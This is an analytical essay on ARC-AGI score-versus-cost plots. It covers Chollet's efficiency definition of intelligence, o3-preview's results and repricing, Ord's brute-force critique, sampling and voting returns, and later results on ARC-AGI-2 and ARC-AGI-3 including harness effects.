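# What ARC-AGI score-versus-cost curves imply about test-time compute

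## The test, the plot and intelligence as efficiency, 2019 to 2024

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a family of puzzle tests that people find easy and that its makers built to be hard for AI. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the original test in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs contests on the puzzles and tests commercial models. Since December 2024 the Foundation has plotted each model's score against the dollars spent to get it. People have drawn many conclusions from these curves, from how much ability money can buy to how soon machines will undercut human labour. Much of the disagreement arises because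 the horizontal axis measures dollars, which are not part of the 2019 definition.

### One puzzle

The 2019 test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 tasks. Each task starts with typically two to five demonstration pairs, in which the same unstated rule turns an input grid of coloured cells into an output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has at most two attempts to draw the matching output. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours.

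*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) shows an example task in which the input is a mostly black grid with a few single coloured cells scattered over it. In the output, each red cell has gained four yellow cells touching its corners, each blue cell has gained four orange cells touching its sides, and cells of other colours stay unchanged. After seeing two or three input-output pairs, most people can work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The next task has a different rule, so solving this one helps very little. Beyond the demonstrations, a solver needs only what children typically know by age four about objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

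Of the 1,000 tasks, 800 are public. The Foundation keeps 100 private for contests and uses another 100, called "semi-private", to test commercial models, which requires sending the questions to the model owners' servers.

### Spending more at answer time

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computing a model uses while it answers, as opposed to the computing used to train it. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a recent shift by AI companies towards scaling it up. A model can use test-time compute on a puzzle in two main ways.

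One is longer reasoning. The model writes intermediate steps before answering, measured in tokens (roughly, fragments of words), and a company can train or set it to write more. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, which were evidently enough, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons harder, used 138,000.

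The other is to run the model many times on the same puzzle and combine the samples into one answer, for instance by taking the most common grid. A program can sometimes choose the answer better than a vote can. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs per task, ran them on the demonstration pairs, and used the results to pick which to submit.

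A curve on the plot can show the effect of spending on more samples or on longer reasoning, since both are measured in dollars on the same axis. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the post that started the cost reporting, covers two runs of o3-preview, an unreleased OpenAI model, on 100 tasks. One run used 6 samples per task and 33.5 million tokens in total, and the other used 1,024 samples per task and 5.7 billion tokens. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the comparison varied the number of samples but not the length of the reasoning. Many later curves instead come from turning up a model's reasoning setting.

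### Reading the plot

The vertical axis is the percentage of tasks solved. The horizontal axis is cost per task, normally on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. Each dot is one system at one setting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a line joins dots for one model at different reasoning levels.

Take an invented model, A, with these results:

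| Cost per task | $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

On a logarithmic axis the four dots form a straight line, and it is easy to see steady progress in it. In symbols, with score $S$ in percent and cost $c$ in dollars,

$$S = 30 + 10\log_{10} c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 10^{(S-30)/10}.$$

The second form is more useful because it puts score in the exponent, showing that cost rises exponentially as score climbs steadily. Going from 20% to 30% costs an extra 90 cents per puzzle, while going from 40% to 50% costs an extra $90. Doubling the spending adds about three points anywhere on the line. If the line stayed straight, 80% would cost $100,000 per puzzle. It can't stay straight forever, since scores stop at 100%, and ARC Prize describes real curves as typically flattening out as thinking time grows. On an ordinary linear cost axis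 running to $100, the first three dots would crowd into the leftmost tenth of the chart, and the rest of the line would look nearly flat.

If a new model B scores 35% at $0.50, it beats A's $1 dot on both score and cost. That dot then drops off the *efficiency frontier*, the set of systems that no other system beats on both. A's other three dots stay on it. A new model can therefore move the frontier without changing the shape of any existing model's curve.

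ARC Prize's current testing policy is to use a single run rather than average several. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points if the tasks are treated as a random draw, so small gaps between dots on the plot may mean nothing. The cost figure is the number of tokens multiplied by the seller's public price, rather than what the seller spends on chips and electricity.

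### What Chollet defined in 2019

Chollet first argued that skill at a task is a bad guide to intelligence because a developer can get skill by other means. ARC Prize still says that unlimited priors (built-in knowledge) or training data let developers "buy" levels of skill, but this argument doesn't mention thinking time.

The definition that follows makes intelligence the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks it has not met. Stripped of its indices, the formula is

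$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right].$$

The full version also averages over the sequences of training situations a system might go through, and weights the tasks to make skill comparable across them. The terms are as follows.

- *Skill* is the level of performance the system reaches on the task.
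- *Generalization difficulty* measures how far the real task departs from the practice material. Take the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material, and ask what share of the shortest real solution it leaves unexplained. If the practice solution simply works on the test, the difficulty is zero.
- *Priors* are the share of the solution already present in the system before it starts learning the task.
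- *Experience* is the relevant information the system takes in while learning. Repeating something it already knows adds nothing.

So if two systems reach the same skill on the same hard-to-anticipate task, the system that started with less prior knowledge and had less experience is more intelligent. Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs. No general procedure can compute those lengths, so nobody can calculate a model's score from the formula. ARC is a practical substitute that limits prior knowledge to what small children know, gives every solver the same few demonstrations, and makes each task new.

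The formula leaves out computation, as Chollet acknowledges in a short passage after the derivation. The formalism covers only efficiency with information, which he considered the most useful angle for AI research at the time. The passage lists other efficiencies that could be added, for example as a penalty term: the computation needed to run a solution, the computation needed to find one, time, energy, and risk. Test-time compute on an ARC puzzle is mostly the computation needed to find a solution, so the 2019 definition treated the quantity on today's horizontal axis as an optional addition.

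In 2025, when ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, it called the efficiency with which capabilities are "acquired and deployed" a defining part of intelligence. The word "deployed" was new. A sceptic could object more basically to reducing intelligence to efficiency. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to *On the Measure of Intelligence* written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence comes down to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The other speaker asks what "efficiency" means in the definition, and it is fair to ask the same about the plots.

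### Data, actions and dollars

At least three answers are in circulation.

The 2019 sense of efficiency is *data efficiency*, meaning how little information a system needs to learn. Any evidence of it on ARC-AGI-1 comes from the score, since every solver gets the same demonstrations. That evidence is imperfect because a modern model has also trained on a large part of the internet, and possibly on the 800 public ARC tasks.

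*Action efficiency* is how few moves a system makes before it succeeds in an unfamiliar environment. The measure was introduced with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) names data, time, compute and risk as separate resources, then combines them all into this one count. The count does not really capture compute, because reasoning steps inside the model do not count as actions. A model can think for an hour between two moves without lowering its score. The ARC-AGI-3 plot still shows cost separately, on the horizontal axis.

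*Dollar efficiency* is the one on that axis, in every version of the plot.

A system can learn from little data and still be expensive to run, or the reverse. One system might work out a wholly new rule from three demonstrations, but only after $1,000 of reasoning. Another might have trained on millions of machine-made puzzles resembling the test, and answer for a tenth of a cent because it more or less recognises each one. The second system would sit at the far left of the plot, on the frontier, but its score under Chollet's formula would be much lower because of its experience. A dot that moves left over time could reflect better reasoning or just more practice beforehand, and the plot doesn't show which.

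### Whether cost belongs in the measure

The best argument for counting cost comes from brute-force search. Such a search takes a small language of grid operations, such as rotate, recolour and crop, tries every program in it, shortest first, and keeps any that reproduce the demonstrations. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs, so the cost grows exponentially with program length, but the search requires no insight. ARC Prize said in its 2024 post *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that this kind of search could solve ARC-AGI with no compute limit, and that limits "force researchers to reckon with efficiency". According to Chollet, basic enumeration had already achieved up to 50%.

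That last figure, near 50%, supports less than it seems to because it pools results from different teams. The best single entry in the first contest, in 2020, scored 20%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly by variants of brute-force search. They take this as a sign that almost half the test was open to computationally intensive search. But the 2024 report describes the same 49% as the work of a "relatively low-compute" strategy, and the argument can't rest on both descriptions. If the pooled search used little compute, it showed that many of the puzzles were too easy, and a cost axis would not have exposed this because the pooled entry would have looked good on a score-cost plot. The claim that unlimited money would solve the remaining tasks is still an extrapolation. So is the 2024 estimate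 that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. As Chollet and colleagues note in the 2024 report, any approach based on search can score higher with more compute, so a score describes an approach at a given budget. Anyone comparing two systems needs to know what each one cost to run. This is a good reason to print cost next to the score, but it doesn't show that cost is part of intelligence, just as needing the distance to interpret a runner's time doesn't make distance part of being fast.

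The problem with measuring efficiency in dollars is that the price of running a fixed system changes. Better hardware and competition let last year's model answer the same puzzles with the same tokens for less money, but that doesn't make it more intelligent. The smaller o3-preview run shows how far a point on the plot can move when the model stays the same. OpenAI had set no public price for it, so the ARC Prize Foundation used prices from related models. Ord (2025) noticed in April of that year that the estimate had gone from $20 to $200 a task. ARC Prize has since repriced the run again and lists $26. The score did not change either time. At 335,000 tokens a task, those figures correspond to about $60, $600 and $80 per million tokens.

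The human cost of solving a task also depends on what is counted. The Foundation chose cost because it considered it the measure most directly comparable between people and machines, and it estimates that a person can be paid about $5 to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. That figure reflects wages more than the brain's efficiency, since the person uses only a few cents' worth of energy on the task. A model that solves the task for $1 is therefore cheaper than a person if one counts pay, but more expensive if one counts energy.

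In its December 2024 post, the Foundation calls cost an "initial proxy for efficiency" and leaves open what the right metric would be. The big practical advantage of using cost is that prices are public, while companies rarely disclose how large their models are or what hardware runs them, so outsiders cannot measure the compute directly. List prices seem good enough for comparing two systems tested in the same month, but over several years, price differences reflect changes in the market as well as in the models.

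The Foundation has dealt with brute force mainly by capping budgets. Its public leaderboard, opened in 2024 for systems that use commercial models, had a limit of $10,000. The current policy applies that limit to each semi-private run, or an average of $100 a task for 100 tasks. The contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, had a much lower limit. In 2024 each entry had 12 hours on one P100 graphics processor, with no internet connection, for 100 tasks. That was about $10 of computing, or ten cents a task. For 2025, ARC Prize required a score of 85% at roughly $2.50 a task to win its $700,000 Grand Prize.

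As of early December 2024, the best ARC-AGI-1 scores were 55.5% on Kaggle and 53.6% on the public leaderboard, even though the public leaderboard allowed a budget 1,000 times larger. Chollet and colleagues inferred that massive compute might not be necessary to beat the test. The comparison is loose, because the leading teams used different methods on different sets of hidden tasks. The leading Kaggle entries retrained a small model on each puzzle's demonstrations during the test, which entrants using commercial models on the public leaderboard mostly could not do. Later in December, o3-preview took first place on the public leaderboard with a run within the $10,000 limit, and scored higher in a second run that used 172 times the compute.

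## The o3 results and the logarithmic reading, December 2024 to April 2025

OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation presented the o3-preview results on 20 December 2024. Earlier general-purpose language models had done badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, solved about a third of the tasks at its highest setting. o3-preview solved 75.7% of the 100 semi-private tasks with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase" in what AI could do. Within weeks, people were also treating the two scores as points on a curve of score against cost, which made the result look much less impressive.

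### What 172 times the compute bought

The larger run gained 11.8 points for about 172 times the compute. Per tenfold rise, that is

$$\frac{87.5-75.7}{\log_{10}172}=\frac{11.8}{2.24}\approx 5.3\ \text{points},$$

or 1.6 points per doubling. Failures fell by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. They also halved on the 400 public tasks, from 17.2% to 8.5%, for about 86 times the tokens.

The two runs differed in the number of samples, not their length, so this slope doesn't measure the effect of longer reasoning. The nearest evidence on that comes from o1, which had three effort settings. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists o1's scores as 20.5% at $0.43 a task, 31% at $0.79 and 35% at $1.31. That works out to about 30 points per tenfold rise in cost from the lowest setting to the highest.

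Part of the difference arises because a score near 100% has little room to rise. Comparing odds instead of scores accounts for this. The odds of o1 solving a task rose from 0.26 to 0.54 with three times the money, while o3-preview's rose from 3.1 to 7.0 with 172 times the compute. Both roughly doubled, but o1 needed a much smaller increase in resources. I would not rely on the exact o1 slope, though.

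 The chart that Ord worked from in January 2025 put the same model between 25% and 32%, which would roughly halve it.

The o3-preview slope is uncertain too. If the 100 tasks are a random draw, the standard errors are about 4 points on the lower score and 3 on the higher. Even if the larger run solved everything the smaller one did, the true slope could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2.5 to 8 points per tenfold rise. In January 2025, ARC Prize nevertheless described both o1 and o3 as improving logarithmically with compute. For o3-preview, this was an assumption, because two points can't establish the shape of a curve.

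### Three prices for the same tokens

The Foundation's repricing of the smaller run also applied to the larger one, which used 57 million tokens per task. The repricing changed only the assumed token price.

| Estimate | Assumed price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| To early 2025 | $60 (o1) | $20 | $3,400 |
| From March 2025 | $600 (o1-pro) | $200 | about $34,000 |
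| From December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26 | $4,560 |

Knoop explained the March change to TechCrunch, in a story that BusinessGhana carried. He thought o1-pro was the closer comparison, given the amount of test-time compute o3-preview used. The $34,000 in the table is tokens times price. Published figures for that period are lower. Sherwood News ran the headline *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, and Chollet and colleagues gave $20,000 in May 2025.

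The Foundation's current figures for the public tasks seem to mix two of these prices. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, recorded the original cost of the smaller public run as $6,677. The Foundation now lists ten times that, $66,772, which matches the o1-pro price. Its figure for the larger public run, $760,000, matches the o3-pro price. Comparing the two current figures therefore makes the larger run look 11 times as expensive, though it used 86 times as many tokens. The semi-private figures don't have this problem.

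A new token price moves both o3-preview points the same distance along a logarithmic cost axis, which leaves the slope unchanged but changes how they compare with everything else on the plot. The price also affects whether the smaller run stayed within the leaderboard's cost limit. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) gives the limit at the time as $10,000 for 500 tasks, public and semi-private combined. For those tasks, the smaller run cost about $8,700 at the first price, $87,000 at the second and $11,600 at the third, so its first place depended on the price the Foundation assumed in December 2024.

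### Ord's argument

In the January 2025 essay that Forethought published, Toby Ord argued that much of the excitement about o1 and o3 came from misreading the charts. He called logarithmic returns disappointing and described exponential cost as "the characteristic signature of brute force", meaning the most basic approach repeated many times. Refined methods can also have exponential costs, and he guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but he complained that OpenAI's charts gave hardly any evidence of this.

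ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had already made a similar comparison, pointing out that any brute-force search produces an exponential curve like the one OpenAI published for o1.

As a real case of brute force, Ord cited *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which models attempted each problem up to 10,000 times independently. The paper measures coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Many of the paper's coverage curves look nearly straight between about 20% and 80% when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, much like OpenAI's curve for o1.

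Ord also objected that the Foundation's chart never showed o1 and o3-preview at the same cost. The smaller o3-preview run used more than 10 times the compute of o1 at low effort, and the larger run used more than 1,000 times. His other objection was that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, so some unknown part of the gain over o1 came from that training.

In January, Ord thought o3-preview was probably on a better trend than o1. The March repricing moved its points a full step to the right on the cost axis. In an April thread, Ord (2025) found the model "barely above the o1 trend" and thought its ARC training could easily explain the remaining advantage. He also calculated that in the larger run the model wrote about 43 million words per task, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, on puzzles his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes.

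The "o1 trend" is a weak baseline because nobody had run o1 at close to these costs. A straight line through the Foundation's January scores for o1 reaches about 70% at $20 a task and 100% at $200. With the narrower range of scores on Ord's chart, the line reaches about 49% and 64%. Whether o3-preview's 75.7% is above or below the trend therefore depends on which o1 scores and which token price one uses. The objection about training is stronger, though Ord overstates it in his thread by referring to the public test set. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said it had used 75% of the public *training* set, which does not include the hidden tasks. Practice with the format probably still helped, but as of April 2025 OpenAI had released no results showing how much.

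Ord said he would be impressed by a curve that levels off at a higher score or has a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead, but the exponent is half as large, so the slope on the plot doubles. If a curve only shifts left, each score costs less by the same constant factor, which Ord didn't regard as great progress.

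This seems to undervalue leftward shifts. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family have curves with similar slopes but different horizontal positions, so a better model in the family mainly shifts the curve. The shifts can be large. Greenblatt's 2024 post *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes showing the model the output of its failed programs so it can try to fix them. With this step, he reached 50% using about 8,000 programs per task. He estimated that sampling alone with his best prompt would have needed 100,000.

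### Where the straight line comes from

Even blind repetition doesn't give logarithmic returns on any single problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how a slow, smooth curve can emerge from this. A benchmark contains problems with very different values of $p$, including many on which the model almost never succeeds, and the average over all of them improves far more slowly than most of its parts.

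A model might have a 1 in 10 chance per attempt of solving one puzzle, a 1 in 100 chance of solving a second, and so on down to 1 in 100,000 for a fifth. About ten attempts will probably solve the first puzzle, about a hundred the second, and each further tenfold increase adds roughly one more. The score therefore rises about 20 points with each tenfold increase in attempts. This is a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis because the puzzles' difficulties happen to be evenly spaced on that scale.

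The same could happen with longer reasoning. If one puzzle needs a thousand tokens of thought, the next ten thousand and the next a hundred thousand, even a model that reasons well will show a straight line when its score is plotted against the logarithm of cost. So the line may reflect the mix of easy and hard puzzles on the test as much as how the model solves them.

### Choosing without the answer key

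*Large Language Monkeys* measures coverage, which counts a task as solved if any sample is correct. On a task where $p$ is 1%, coverage is about 6% with 6 samples and practically 100% with 1,024. But o3-preview had to reduce its 1,024 samples to at most two grids without being told which were correct.

OpenAI has not published how it did this. Chollet speculated in December 2024 that the model searched through possible chains of reasoning with the help of an evaluator model. According to Interconnects, a simple vote was enough to explain the numbers. At o1's price, $5,000 would buy about 80 million tokens, far too many for one chain of reasoning. Divided among 1,024 separate answers, that is about 78,000 tokens each, a believable length that requires no search. In ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (June 2025), Knoop described the general technique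 as parallel sampling followed by "voting" or consensus, and cited o3-preview's separate setting for the number of samples as an example.

Extra samples can help a vote much less than they help coverage. With two guesses allowed, a correct grid that appears in 1% of samples is chosen only if at most one wrong grid appears more often. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they don't change how likely the model is to produce each answer. Brown and colleagues measured both effects on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, with the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best score from choosing an answer, either by vote or with a model trained to grade answers, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

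If o3-preview did use a vote, then the dozen or so tasks it gained were mostly ones where the right grid was already among its most common answers but six samples were too few to show it, rather than ones it solved by luck. This suggests that the gains would soon run out. Voting levelled off at around 100 samples in the experiments by Brown and colleagues, and two data points can't rule out the same pattern here. In that case, o3-preview would have gained nearly 10 points per tenfold rise in samples up to about 100 and nothing afterwards, and nine tenths of the larger run's compute would have been wasted.

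Chollet responded to the charge of brute force by saying, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Greenblatt's experiment is the closest thing to a test of this claim. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, scored 9% on the public tasks when asked directly and about 50% when Greenblatt sampled thousands of programs from it, so extra compute helped a lot. But his method also relied on checking the programs against the demonstrations, and he spent six days on prompts and other improvements. He estimated that even 70% would take about 2 million samples per task. Chollet's claim therefore looks right for any realistic budget, though nobody has shown that it holds in principle.

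The experiments so far give very different returns:

| What the extra compute paid for | Score | Points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| o1 on ARC-AGI-1, longer reasoning | 20.5% to 35% | 30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite, any correct attempt counts | 15.9% to 56% | 17 |
| GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1, programs checked on the demonstrations | 3 points per doubling | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B on MATH, any correct attempt counts | 82.9% to 98.44% | 8 |
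| o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1, samples merged | 75.7% to 87.5% | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B on MATH, one answer chosen | 40.50% to 41.41% | 0.5 |

Scores from repeated sampling rose faster than o3-preview's when a perfect checker was available, but barely rose without a checker. The slope depends on the test, the starting score and whether correct answers can be recognised, so neither a shallow slope nor a straight line shows that a system is using brute force. Ord was right that the shape of the curve could not show that o3-preview was doing something better than brute force, but it could not show that o3-preview was using brute force either.

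The height of the curve is more informative. With six samples, o3-preview scored about 25 points more than GPT-4o did with 8,000. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and each o3-preview sample was very long, but a gap that size is hard to explain by repeated sampling. Ord's disappointment with the gain from extra samples seems fair, since 172 times the compute only halved the failures.

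### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different model from o3-preview. OpenAI told the Foundation that it used less test-time compute, had not been trained directly on ARC tasks, and had been adapted for chat and images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that it was also smaller. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and the Foundation marked the rest wrong.

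At high effort, the model answered 37 of the 100 tasks before ARC Prize abandoned the run. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off the leaderboard because the easier tasks tended to finish first. Wrong answers also tended to use more tokens than right ones. A model spends longer on puzzles it finds hard, so this doesn't mean that thinking longer does harm.

Ord estimated that o3's score at medium effort was 22 points above o1's, about half of o3-preview's 45-point lead, and was more impressed by how much cheaper the new model was. By June the Foundation had a complete run at high effort, in which o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50 a task, compared with o1's 20.5% at $0.43. This was close to the equal-cost comparison Ord had asked for in January. o3 scored about three times as high, although some of its advantage may have come from lower token prices.

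## Whether compute bought a score or generality, 2025 to 2026

A sceptic could accept that o3 beat o1 at a similar cost and still doubt that either model had become more general. ARC-AGI-1 had been public since 2019, and a model that has learned the usual ideas (recolour, reflect, fill the hole) can keep combining them until something fits the demonstrations. If extra compute just lengthens this search through familiar ideas, a high score at high spending should not carry over to new tasks that people find easy, because those tasks need ideas the model hasn't learned.

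The Decoder quotes the ARC Prize Foundation making a version of this argument in March 2025, when it said that intelligence means finding the solution "efficiently, not exhaustively". Two later tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, make it possible to check the argument. A low score on a new test can't confirm it alone, because the test may be harder. It also matters how quickly and cheaply models' scores recover, and whether they recover because the models practised on similar puzzles.

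### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids but usually combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. The Foundation designed the tasks to resist brute-force search. At the launch in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without a reasoning mode and single digits for reasoning systems. Chollet and colleagues give these scores as of May 2025:

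| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Icecuber, 2020 contest winner | 17.0% | 1.6% |

They treat scores below 5% as noise. Heavy spending did not help much either. The Decoder's launch report lists "o3-low" at 4% for about $200 a task. That model must be o3-preview, since OpenAI had not yet released o3.

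This collapse is what we would expect if the critique were right, but it happened to every kind of system. The ARChitects' entry ran on cheap contest hardware, and its score fell as far as o3's. The launch results therefore show that ARC-AGI-1 scores carried over badly, but not that expensive scores carried over worse than cheap ones.

"Easy for people" also needs a qualification. The Foundation tried out candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. Testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, typically in two or three minutes. A panel of people can therefore solve the whole test, but one ordinary person would probably miss about a third of it.

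### Refinement loops and familiar puzzles

Within nine months, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a task. The highest verified score in ARC Prize's December analysis (2025) came from a *refinement loop*, which uses feedback to improve a candidate solution step by step. The startup Poetiq built the loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's score from 31% at $0.81 a task to 54% at $31.

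The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes how the loop works. The model writes a program for the puzzle, the system runs and checks it, and the model repairs any errors. The system then combines several independent runs. The gain was 23 points for 38 times the money, or

$$\frac{54-31}{\log_{10}(31/0.81)}\approx 14.5\ \text{points per tenfold rise in cost}.$$

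That is nearly three times the return on o3-preview's extra samples, and the difference is probably due partly to the starting score and partly to the checking. A program can test its guesses against the demonstrations in an ARC puzzle, but many problems outside ARC offer no similar check. The Foundation called the refinement systems it was seeing "domain-specific", but thought such methods could spread to any task with a feedback signal. Poetiq told a critic that its solver was specialised but that the system behind it was meant for general use.

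Some of the extra spending was clearly wasted. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used 138,000 reasoning tokens on the puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96. According to ARC Prize, the higher reasoning modes produce more tokens even when a task doesn't need them. But longer reasoning leaves room for more checking, so solving harder puzzles may require some waste on easy ones.

The same analysis contains the most direct evidence that models were familiar with ARC. ARC's data files store each colour as a digit, and the Foundation's test prompt mentions neither ARC nor its colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think still wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The Foundation concluded that the model had learned from plenty of ARC data. It believed that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and -2, but it did not know whether companies intended this or how much it helped.

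A model can know the colour code without knowing the rule of an unseen puzzle. Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks is a better test of memorisation. Poetiq noted that many of the models it built on did much worse on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks than on the public ones, but those sets were not matched for difficulty, so the drop could reflect memorisation or harder tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation matched average human accuracy across the sets to within one percentage point, so a large drop there would be strong evidence of memorisation.

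At least one system from 2025 could not have relied on what it learned from other puzzles. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designer did, however, know what ARC puzzles look like.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) tested whether further training would improve the model behind the 2025 contest winner, which had already trained on 3.26 million puzzle samples. Training on another 1,920 real ARC tasks raised its average score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks from 28.96% to 31.72%. Adding up to 95,993 machine-made puzzles brought no further improvement, but those puzzles did not look much like ARC. The output kept the input's shape in 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The result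 shows that additional training can stop helping, but it provides little evidence of how much the original 3.26 million samples contributed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, removed the demonstrations. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and must discover what the objects do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

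Later levels count for more. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the weight rises in proportion to the level number. In a six-level game, an agent that plays the first level perfectly and then gets stuck would earn only

$$\frac{1}{1+2+3+4+5+6}\approx 4.8\%.$$

A score near zero can therefore hide some early success. The baseline is also demanding: OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

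The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, got about 0.4%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and traced the failures to three recurring errors. This result fits the critique better than any earlier one, because a model that had nearly mastered one set of novel puzzles made almost no progress on another that ordinary people could play.

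In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score "scandalous" for a model so strong elsewhere. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI blamed much of the low score on the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and controls what information carries over between moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking that led to them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it grows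 too long. The model then no longer had to work out the game afresh on each turn, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

Zeng and colleagues' harness makes the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, and a pair of Anthropic models reached 98.98%. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which inflates the total. The team could also study the public games beforehand. Still, with the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on these games across the three harnesses. Outside software could therefore supply much of what the model lacked in the official test.

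### Why more thinking cost less

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026, changed the picture again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The costs are for the whole semi-private test:

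| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

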